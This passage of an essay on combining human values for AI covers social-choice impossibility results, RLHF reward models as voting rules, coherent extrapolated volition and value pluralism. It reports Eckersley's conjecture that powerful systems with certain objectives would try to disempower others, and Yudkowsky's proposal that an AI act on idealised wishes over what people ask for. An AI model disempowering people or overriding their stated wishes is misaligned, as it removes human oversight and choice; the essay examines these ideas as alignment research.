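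A natural remedy is to score everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1, as the original scores already do. This assumes that P and Q have the same amount at stake, which may be false if Q hardly cares and P's life depends on the result. It also makes the ranking depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, suppose there is a fourth future, W, which P places as far below Z as Z is below X, and which Q scores 0.5. P's scores for X, Y and Z then become 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the sums become 1 for X, 1.3 for Y and 1.5 for Z. Adding an option that is terrible for P therefore moves the choice from Y to Z, P's least favourite of the original three.

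People do make interpersonal comparisons all the time, as when parents decide which child needs help more. Sen pointed out that such comparisons can be useful without being exact. In his example, Nero enjoyed the burning of Rome, but we can be sure that the other Romans lost more than he gained, even if we don't know exactly how to weigh his welfare against theirs. In the case of P and Q, someone confident that the multiplier lies between 0.9 and 1.1 can recommend Y, but someone who can only place it between 0.5 and 2 can't rank the three futures at all. Rough comparisons give a partial ranking, which may be enough to rule out disasters but not to choose between two good societies.

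### Futures with different populations

Adding 10 to all of Q's scores would not change the ranking, because the totals for X, Y and Z would each rise by 10, but it could change the ranking if Q existed in only some of them. An AI that shaped the distant future would affect who is born and how many people there are, so the sum also needs a zero point, a level of welfare at which adding a life leaves the total unchanged.

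The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that fixing such a scale doesn't remove the difficulty. Eckersley presents several of his results, of which the simplest uses four conditions:

1. Quality: at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
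3. Inequality aversion: if enough people at a low level join a better-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to share any level between the two.
4. Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Suppose a million people live at level 100, where level 1 is a life barely worth living, and theirs is the population that the quality condition refers to. Under dominance addition, raising them to level 101 and adding 100 million people at level 1 makes the outcome no worse. Under inequality aversion, moving all 101 million people to level 2 is then at least as good, provided that 100 million is enough people. It is enough on a simple sum, because the total rises from 201 million to 202 million. Under egalitarian dominance, raising everyone to level 3 is better still. The population of 101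 million at level 3 is therefore better than the original million at level 100. But level 3 is still barely worth living, so the quality condition requires the original population to be at least as good as the larger one.

Familiar theories avoid the contradiction by violating at least one of the conditions. Maximising total welfare violates the quality condition, a result philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare violates dominance addition and, more strangely, can favour adding one tortured person over adding many people with good lives. If a hundred people are at level 90, adding a thousand at level 80 lowers the average to about 81, while adding one tortured person at level −100 lowers it only to about 88.

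Arrow's theorem concerns disagreement between people, but one person can hold all four of Arrhenius's convictions, even though they can't all be true. Knowing exactly how much everyone gains or loses doesn't remove the contradiction, because the example already assumes a common scale of welfare.

### Whether an AI should have one certain objective

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single objective that ranks all outcomes with certainty. In his view, learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors who hold all four convictions will express them when they compare outcomes, and any complete ranking the system learns must violate at least one of those convictions. He proposes two ways of making the objective uncertain instead.

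One option is to leave some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that in a cycle like the one above, the AI must leave at least two open. If it left open only whether the million at level 100 are better than the crowd at level 3, its other three comparisons would still imply by transitivity that the crowd is better.

The other is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%. At least one condition must therefore have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of n steps, the corresponding minimum is 1/n.

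Spizzirri's objection that an AI must eventually do one thing applies here too. Eckersley suggests that the AI could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, though he admits that none is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful systems with open-ended objectives they are certain of will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and one reason to doubt the second is that an AI could assign probabilities to several value functions, put them on a common scale, average them, and pursue the result as single-mindedly as it would any other function.

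Another reply to the impossibility results is to reject one of their conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, which, if true, would make the quality condition false. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI now, given how uncertain the question is and how little political agreement there is. His objection, like Gabriel's warning against imposing a moral theory, leaves open whether a correct function exists. If one does, at least one of the four intuitions is mistaken, and philosophers may eventually work out which. The results are a bigger problem for the shared reading, because if most people hold all four convictions, no value function can represent their shared values without revising them.

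### Reward models as voting rules

Developers of language models already combine many people's values when they train reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns one score for each response from all their comparisons. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the first response scores d higher than the second, the probability that someone prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% when d is 0 and about 67% when d is 0.69.

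Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting this model to people who disagree amounts to a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The best-fitting model correctly predicts each response's average win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. The proof assumes that the developers know the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair, and that the model can score each response separately.

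The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 51 annotators rank Ease first, Effort second and Garden third, and 49 rank Effort first, Garden second and Ease third. Ease beats each alternative by 51 to 49. But Effort wins 74.5% of its comparisons, because everyone prefers it to Garden, while Ease wins 51% and Garden 24.5%. The reward model therefore ranks Effort first. If the developers had left Garden out, it would have ranked Ease first. The Borda count thus violates independence, though it satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so the developers' choice of alternatives helps determine whose values prevail. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which would put Ease first.

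Near-copies of a response can also change the rewards, because each extra wording of the same answer counts as another opponent. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, though someone has to decide which responses count as similar. Real reward models can also fail because they compute scores from a limited set of features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a model whose score is a linear function of fixed features can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This violates the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

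No set of scores can fit a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with the same proportions as Mira, Tomas and Ada, in which two thirds of people prefer each option to the next one round the circle. To fit each majority, the preferred option's score would have to be about 0.69 higher than the next one's. The three gaps would then add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between scores round a circle always add up to zero. The Borda scores are equal, and the best-fitting model gives all three options the same reward, as it would if nobody had any preference.

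Dong and colleagues find that representing responses in finer detail loses less information about people's preferences but can expose more of these cycles, which no single score can fit. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

It is less clear how common cycles are in practice. Dong and colleagues cite *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) for the result that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast. Any such probability depends on assumptions about how preferences vary, and people with similar needs and upbringings don't rank options at random. A cycle somewhere among thousands of responses is also less troubling than one among the best few.

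### How much value the comparisons lose

Even without a cycle, a single comparison doesn't reveal how strongly someone feels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average value can be lost as a result. They assume that each person values each response between 0 and 1, and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the average value that was possible.

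They also assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 5, someone who values two options at 1 and 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time.

Suppose about 20% of people value one future at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that future at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With these numbers, every comparison comes out at 50–50, because the minority's reliable choices balance the majority's wavering ones. The minority's favourite has an average value of about 0.20 and each of the others about 0.08, but a method that sees one comparison per person can't tell which future is the special one. If there are many futures, it will almost certainly miss it. From an example of this kind, Gölz and colleagues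 prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

when each person supplies a single comparison and there are many options. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can promise more than about 40% of the best possible average.

RLHF can do worse. If the trained model can differ from the original by any amount, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most proportional to β². Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, most comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never produces. A tiny minority strongly prefers a second response to the popular one, which gives the second response a slightly higher reward than a third that is better for nearly everyone. Because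 the trained model must stay close to the original, it can't switch to the popular response, so it produces the second response instead of the third.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids the exponential loss and achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. For Mira, Tomas and Ada, that lottery would give each society a one-third chance. This reflects their disagreement, but they would still end up with only one society.

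*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reaches a more favourable conclusion about RLHF. It analyses a version that limits how extreme the rewards can be, and attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the original model produces. If the two have the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they differ, then in a representative case it grows roughly with β times a measure of the mismatch. The subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and the lay summary describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The limit of about 40% at β = 5 still applies, so "decent" is relative to the difficulty of the problem. These are worst cases, though, and outcomes for real populations may be much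 better.

All these guarantees depend on how the model of choice compares the strength of different people's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that Q would choose more consistently if Q's values tripled, so the unit of Q's scale is not arbitrary. But the model can use consistency to compare people only because it assumes that everyone has the same β. Someone with mild preferences who chose very consistently would appear to care intensely. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), without further assumptions no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner at random.

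More information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population, and that the time people take to answer can indicate how strongly they feel. Developers could then optimise for any combination of people's values, but they would still have to choose which. For example, if one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, both have the same average value, so preferring the first requires some other reason.

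## Whether reflection would bring human values together

Combining people's values would be easier if they were more alike. Some disagreements come from ignorance or haste and might disappear if everyone learned more and thought longer. The more people already agree, the fewer disagreements reflection would have to resolve.

### How far values agree now

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (*Is It Good to Cooperate?*, 2019) looked for moral rules that every society accepts. They think morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to predict that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess. They examined ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more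 than 600 sources, according to Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Wherever the accounts recorded a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, it was positive. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region.

This is good evidence that societies don't reverse these rules, but weaker evidence that every society has all seven. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper about belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that databases built from ethnographies have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples. If an ethnographer wrote nothing about property, readers can't tell whether the society had no rule about it or the ethnographer never asked. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which underlies ideas of moral purity. Curry and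 colleagues also allow that people may condemn cooperation when it damages a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This exception is sensible, but it makes their prediction harder to refute.

People who agree on a rule can also disagree a lot about how important it is. In older surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society was at least moderate in only 60 of 84. Returning injuries is one of the seven rules, yet only 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by kin groups as legitimate, and 38 of those 90 regarded it as a duty. People may agree more closely about what is wrong. In a study listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement, people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial acts. They largely agreed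 on how far to tolerate each act, how much official punishment it deserved and how the acts ranked.

A value function needs weights as well as a list of values. Suppose Mira and Tomas both value safety and bravery, and are comparing two possible futures, Ease and Effort. They agree that Ease scores 10 for safety and 2 for bravery, while Effort scores 6 and 8. Mira gives safety a weight of 0.7 and bravery 0.3, so Ease gets 7.6 and Effort 6.6. Tomas reverses the weights, so Ease gets 4.4 and Effort 7.4. Mira therefore prefers Ease and Tomas prefers Effort, even though they share these values and agree on the facts. A survey that asked only whether safety and bravery are good would not reveal this disagreement.

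Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will steer towards the best futures, gives further reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from present agreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all want more of them. A hedonist, who cares only about pleasure, and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more power, the hedonist might turn life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the other person would consider a poor result. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

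Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but they can be far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection has no common destination. If it is more like walking downhill into the same valley, people will get closer together the farther they go.

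### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want after learning more, thinking longer and growing wiser. The wishes people would then share are their coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would act on these rather than on what people ask for.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B, because he chose A only by mistake. A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has given him what he asked for without helping him.

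This case is easy because the Fred who knows the truth is almost the same person as the Fred who doesn't. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know how he would design one. He would need years of education, which might change him so much that today's Fred would hardly recognise him. Yet today's Fred already has wishes that apply to the question. He wouldn't want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system.

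Yudkowsky doesn't think people should treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still wants A, his friend should accept that, because humans are bad at predicting one another's wiser selves and too eager to interfere for other people's own good. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer.

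### How the extrapolation works

CEV starts from what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred would know more if he could see into the boxes. Yudkowsky stretches "thought faster" to include thinking better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think for another week and come to prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

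CEV's extrapolation also makes people more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, and rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. But Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. The AI needs no moral rule of its own to reach this conclusion, because it uses Fred's judgement of his own desires.

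Finally, people must have "grown up farther together". People form their values by arguing with others, so an AI that extrapolated each person's values in isolation would get them wrong. It would have to model their conversations too, though people might prefer it to leave out some influences, such as trashy television. Fred can likewise ask the AI to ignore some of his desires. The AI would find out which desires he wants it to count before working out what they imply.

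Yudkowsky describes the reliability of an extrapolation with three measures, which he calls provisional:

- Spread is the unpredictability of the result. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate, her volition about bananas is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person wouldn't want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
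- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the present person. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

### Agreement and vetoes

In CEV, coherence rises when more people share a wish, when they feel it more strongly or hold it as part of a more settled philosophy, and when their wishes are clear and predictable. It falls when others actively oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority therefore doesn't automatically decide, and Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but on a simple sum, each member of the minority would have to care six times as much to balance the majority. Judging that requires comparing the strength of different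 people's preferences, so CEV has the same problem of finding a common scale for them.

Preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. Suppose there are a thousand possible futures. Ruling out one leaves 999 to choose from, while bringing one about rules out all the others. If the extrapolation was wrong, mistakenly ruling out one future usually does much less harm than mistakenly bringing one about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that humanity's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive can understand. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecake. As distance and spread grow, commands to bring outcomes about should lose their force much faster than warnings against them.

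CEV therefore differs from a universal value function that ranks every future. It could rank plenty above famine without ranking Ease against Effort. Yudkowsky meant it mainly as a starting point, from which the AI would ask what program humanity would want it to run. That program might be entirely different. Later in the same essay, he moves his rules about agreement out of the starting program, or at least allows a strong enough consensus to override them, because he worries that if every change required a compromise, people could never agree to stop compromising.

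### If people's wishes don't agree

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why idealised wishes might agree more than present ones. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. People might also want the AI to disregard some of their hatreds. Hatreds tend to oppose one another, as when each side in a war wishes the other harm, whereas the wishes of people who care about everyone reinforce one another. But he doesn't assume that idealised wishes will agree. He says that humanity might not want anything coherent, and that an AI must not give a confident answer by quietly substituting an easier question.

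If people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wants the project to "fail visibly and safely". The AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down. Programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, within limits. In one version, the AI could change only how far it extrapolates and which of two orders of evaluation it uses before giving up. Yudkowsky also suggests a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or veto it.

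The entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in the online encyclopedia Arbital is more confident. It says that if people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. If they appear to agree on nothing, it says, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition. That seems right for disasters, since it would be very surprising if most people came to favour their own destruction. But if programmers treated every failure to agree as a sign of a bad definition, nothing could show that people's values really conflict. The entry acknowledges this danger, and says that a definition that passed after a dozen attempts would probably just have better-hidden flaws.

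Arbital also describes CEV as too difficult for a first attempt at building a very capable AI. It suggests giving the first such system a limited task and saving CEV for a later one.

### Häggström's regress

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that human values may contain contradictions that no amount of reflection could resolve. Any set of values can become coherent if one changes it enough, but perhaps humanity's would first have to lose something central. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, illustrates the worry with a future in which everyone lies in bed, attached to life support, while electrodes give them constant pleasure. Nearly everyone would reject it, he thinks, because nobody there has anything to strive for. His argument continues:

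1. A good future must therefore leave people something to strive for. Call one such future F1.
2. If people in F1 strive for something, they lack it.
3. Let F2 be the same as F1, except that they have it. F2 must be better, or the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for.
4. If F2 still leaves something to strive for, there is a better future F3, and so on.
5. If the series soon leads back to the beds and electrodes, no future is good enough.

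This is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense, since people want what they lack and object once they have it. A single value function can still describe part of the pattern. Suppose people have ten goals, each worth 1 when reached, and that having any goal left to pursue is worth 5. Reaching nine goals scores 14, but reaching all ten scores only 10. An AI maximizing this function would stop at nine. That avoids the contradiction, but it leaves people striving for a tenth goal that would make their lives worse if they reached it.

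A reader of Häggström's post suggested a better answer: valuing the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting unexpected difficulties, overcoming them and looking back on how one has grown. On this view, step 3 fails because F2 contains the thing people wanted but not their effort to get it, so F2 may be worse even though the thing was worth pursuing. The reader conceded that a more complicated theory of the good is harder to give to an AI.

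Häggström doesn't know how serious his example is, and says that another contradiction might be harder to avoid. Arrhenius's four convictions about population are a stronger candidate, because he has proved that they can't all be true. Someone who holds all four must give one up to become consistent. If Mira and Tomas both start with all four and give up different ones, reflection will have made them disagree.

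### Which idealised self

Even someone who could reach consistent values might be able to reach several different sets of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), against the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. If people had a goal stored explicitly in their heads, an AI could give them more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Carlsmith thinks they have only a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits. On the view he examines, the idealisation decides what their values are, so it has no existing set of values to preserve, and the result depends heavily on the method chosen.

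Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but turns many of its readers into egoists. Mira, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. Whether her idealised values are selfish may then depend on whether her idealised self reads it. Before reading it she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the novel had opened her eyes. Carlsmith finds no neutral way to decide which of these views should count.

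Even if we ignored Mira's opinions about the method and gave her idealised self all the facts, she might end up with different values depending on the order in which she learned them, and facts alone don't settle a conflict between things she values for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, for reasons he can't understand. It says that the machines probably aren't conscious, but that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

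An AI could instead use whatever method Mira favours now, though she may be torn between methods or choose one she would regret. It also isn't obvious why her wishes about her own desires should always take priority. If she wants a colleague to fail and also wants to be rid of that desire, she has two conflicting desires, and calling one "higher" doesn't show that it should take priority.

Using the method that her idealised self would favour is circular, like settling a dispute about voting rules by holding a vote under the best rule. Her idealised self's approval of the method isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

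Yudkowsky answers the circularity by having the AI start with the present Mira. The AI gives her more knowledge and more time to think, asks what she now means by wisdom, and uses her answer for the next step. This gives the process a definite starting point, but Yudkowsky accepts that programmers who start from different reasonable definitions might reach different stable results. He doesn't mind, as long as each result is a good place to live. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster could reasonably agree, but his position is a poor defence of the claim that reflection leads everybody to one value function.

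Arbital compares CEV to the scientific method. Two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million could still agree to let an AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people with different values might agree on a method of reflection, which helps explain why rivals might support CEV before they know its result. The comparison is limited because an electron has a mass before anyone measures it, while on the view that Carlsmith criticises, idealisation doesn't measure anything that already existed.

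Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. Hardly any plausible version of himself would devote the world's resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so even a range of idealised selves can agree on what to avoid. He treats those selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values by choosing, much as Chang thinks they do when their reasons don't settle a choice.

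### Who takes part, and in what order

The result of CEV may also depend on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky would begin with every human now alive and use their idealised wishes to decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. This is less arbitrary than letting the programmers decide, but chimpanzees would depend entirely on the sympathy of those already included. A six-month-old infant has no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated her psychology alone might help her become a very powerful infant. Yudkowsky thinks most people's idealised wishes would be for her to be raised as a human, and he prefers to leave that decision to everyone jointly. He admits that in a joint decision, a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to exclude a kinder 20%.

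The order of events affects where reflection leads, because people influence one another. Suppose Mira favours Ease, Tomas favours Effort and eight other people have no view, and each of the eight adopts the view of whoever argues with them first. Nine of the ten end up favouring Ease if Mira reaches all eight first, or Effort if Tomas does. Either result looks like strong agreement, but which one occurs depends only on the order of the conversations.

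The measure of spread is Yudkowsky's safeguard against this. The AI would have to consider both histories, notice that they lead to opposite results and leave the decision open. This makes false agreement less likely, but also means the AI would find less agreement overall. The safeguard can also fail if the AI considers too few histories, and real conversations among billions of people could happen in far more orders than any machine could check.

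### Whether people would converge on the good

Forethought asks whether most people who hold power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. This is a more demanding standard than people's wishes becoming compatible, and the essay calls it "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Wanting the good here means being willing to change one's aims on learning that something else is better. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would keep exactly that aim whatever she learned about morality, doesn't want the good in this sense.

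Advanced AI could help people reflect by correcting factual errors and exposing bad reasoning. Forethought imagines each person using it to run billions of simulations in which she reflects for millions of years. But people might not act on the results. Someone buying a partner's birthday present may suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead her to give the money to a stranger, but still buy the present. Others might allow reflection only within limits, just as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

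Wealth might make people more altruistic, because they run out of things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others. Billionaires' current giving only weakly supports this. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return. A very rich person might also have selfish desires that never run out, such as owning ever more galaxies.

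The essay's main argument concerns whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, as moral realists believe, Forethought expects the truth to seem strange to most people and to demand things they don't want to do. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would require them to give something up. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it.

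If there are no such truths, and what is good for each person to pursue depends on what that person would value after reflection, people will be more willing to act on their conclusions but less likely to reach the same ones. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds can have them most efficiently. Advanced technology might make a vast range of new experiences possible, and Forethought sees no reason why different people would settle on the same few after reflection.

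The realism half of the argument is weaker because it assumes that people would find the truth unwelcome. Moral beliefs have changed a great deal, and people's motives have often changed with them. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, including many abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Most people today don't find it painful to accept such marriages. A truth that seems alien now might likewise seem ordinary to people who grew up with it. Forethought's partial answer is that hearing an argument isn't the same as growing up with its conclusion. For example, it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

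A realist might appeal more directly to history. Slavery has lost its defenders almost everywhere, and women have gained rights in much of the world. Forethought replies that people judge the past by present values, so history naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them industrialised first or won wars, or because they suit economies that need educated workers. An economy in which AI did most of the work might favour other values.

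The apparent progress also depends on what one measures. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of happiness, could regret that families have become smaller. Forethought estimates that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900 and now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Many past reforms happened because the people suffering could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens, people who will never exist, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do this.

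These points weaken the historical argument, but they don't show that all moral change is accidental. Arbital proposes counting a change as progress if it would result from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. By that standard, the Mormon Church's response to government pressure tells us little about where reflection leads. Someone who stopped defending slavery after learning what slaves' lives were like would be better evidence. Most real changes involved both persuasion and pressure, so history can't show how much of today's agreement would survive if people could think without pressure from others.

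Forethought's pessimism also depends on its claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If Ease, Effort and Garden would each achieve 90% of that value on the correct view, people could disagree about them forever without losing much. But if only one very specific future would achieve more than a small fraction of it, even people who agreed about nearly everything might miss that future. The essay argues that this is no reason for despair, because a minority who want the right things could still bargain with everyone else.

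## Whether all values can be realised in one world

Even people who agreed about everything after reflection might want goods that cannot all exist in one world. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address published in The New York Review of Books in 1988, Isaiah Berlin argued that a perfect world containing every great good is incoherent as well as unattainable. If he was right, nobody could build such a world, however powerful their AI.

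### Berlin's argument

Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, found that nearly all the great thinkers he read as a student shared a belief he later called monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* divides it into three claims: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers are compatible. In ethics, the third claim implies that the true answers about how to live fit together into one picture of a perfect life. Condorcet, who described majority cycles, shared this belief, and in a prison cell in 1794 he predicted a happy, just and harmonious world.

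Reading Machiavelli shook Berlin's faith in monism. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and forceful citizens, and he observed that people who practise Christian humility and accept suffering will not create one. He didn't condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought people had to choose. Berlin concluded that two sets of values can both be genuine and still exclude each other. His argument runs:

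1. People have several ultimate values, meaning things they pursue for their own sake.
2. Some of these values, because of what they are, cannot all be fully realised together.
3. A perfect world would fully realise all of them.
4. So the idea of a perfect world contradicts itself.

Values that satisfy the second premise are incompatible, but they may still be commensurable, since someone may know exactly how much of one value they would give up for another.

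According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin defended his pluralism both from ordinary experience and as a necessary truth about values. Experience can show only that values clash in the world people have lived in so far, with its shortages and short lives, so the claim that a world without such clashes is incoherent has to rest on the values themselves. Berlin considers the reply that justice, mercy and other values would stop conflicting in a perfect world. He answers that anyone who says so must mean something else by these words, because values that never conflicted would not be the ones we know. Berlin (1996), in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait*, repeats that such a world "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". Bernard Williams agrees in *Conflicts of values*, arguing that we can't conceive of eliminating every conflict without losing something valuable.

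### Three kinds of conflict

Berlin's examples differ in how well they support the second premise. Mercy and strict justice conflict logically. If a thief deserves three years in prison, strict justice requires the judge to impose exactly three, and mercy requires her to impose fewer. No sentence satisfies both, and more money or intelligence wouldn't help her find one. She can be strict with one thief and merciful to the next, but then she fully realises neither value.

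The conflict between liberty and equality is largely practical. In Berlin's phrase, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", so a government that wants a decent life for the weak has to restrain the strong, but how much depends on circumstances. For example, it wouldn't need to tax the rich to house the poor if machines could build a house for anyone who asked. Part of the conflict is logical, though. If Tomas and Ada both want the final say over the same town, they can't both have it, however much the machines can build.

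Spontaneity and planning conflict within one life, because nobody can act on impulse and follow a careful calculation at the same time, though one person can do each at different times. A society can have both, since a spontaneous painter can live in a city whose water supply other people planned.

A rich future would remove some of these conflicts. Berlin describes an artist who lets his family sink into misery while he creates a masterpiece. Abundance would give the family food and housing, but not the hours he spends painting. If he lived for a thousand years, he could paint for a century and then devote himself to his children, though he still couldn't give his whole life to both painting and them. Separate communities could let some people live by Machiavelli's Roman virtues and others by Christian ones.

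The most stubborn conflicts are over things everyone shares. The same planet can't be both an untouched wilderness and a home for billions. If some people want all communities to be equally wealthy and others want each community to keep what it earns, moving them apart doesn't satisfy both. Some goods may also depend on a whole way of life. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico thought the outlook of the Homeric Greeks, who were cruel and oppressive, made the *Iliad* possible. Later societies can read it, but on his view they can't create anything of the same kind.

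So the second premise is probably true of some values even in a world of plenty, but it rules out less than Berlin's rhetoric suggests. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, takes Berlin's incompatibility to mean that two ends can't be combined at their maximum, which still allows compromise at lower levels. Berlin agrees that people can soften these conflicts by trading some liberty for some equality, and he warns against dramatising them. A world could therefore have a great deal of liberty and equality without having the maximum of either.

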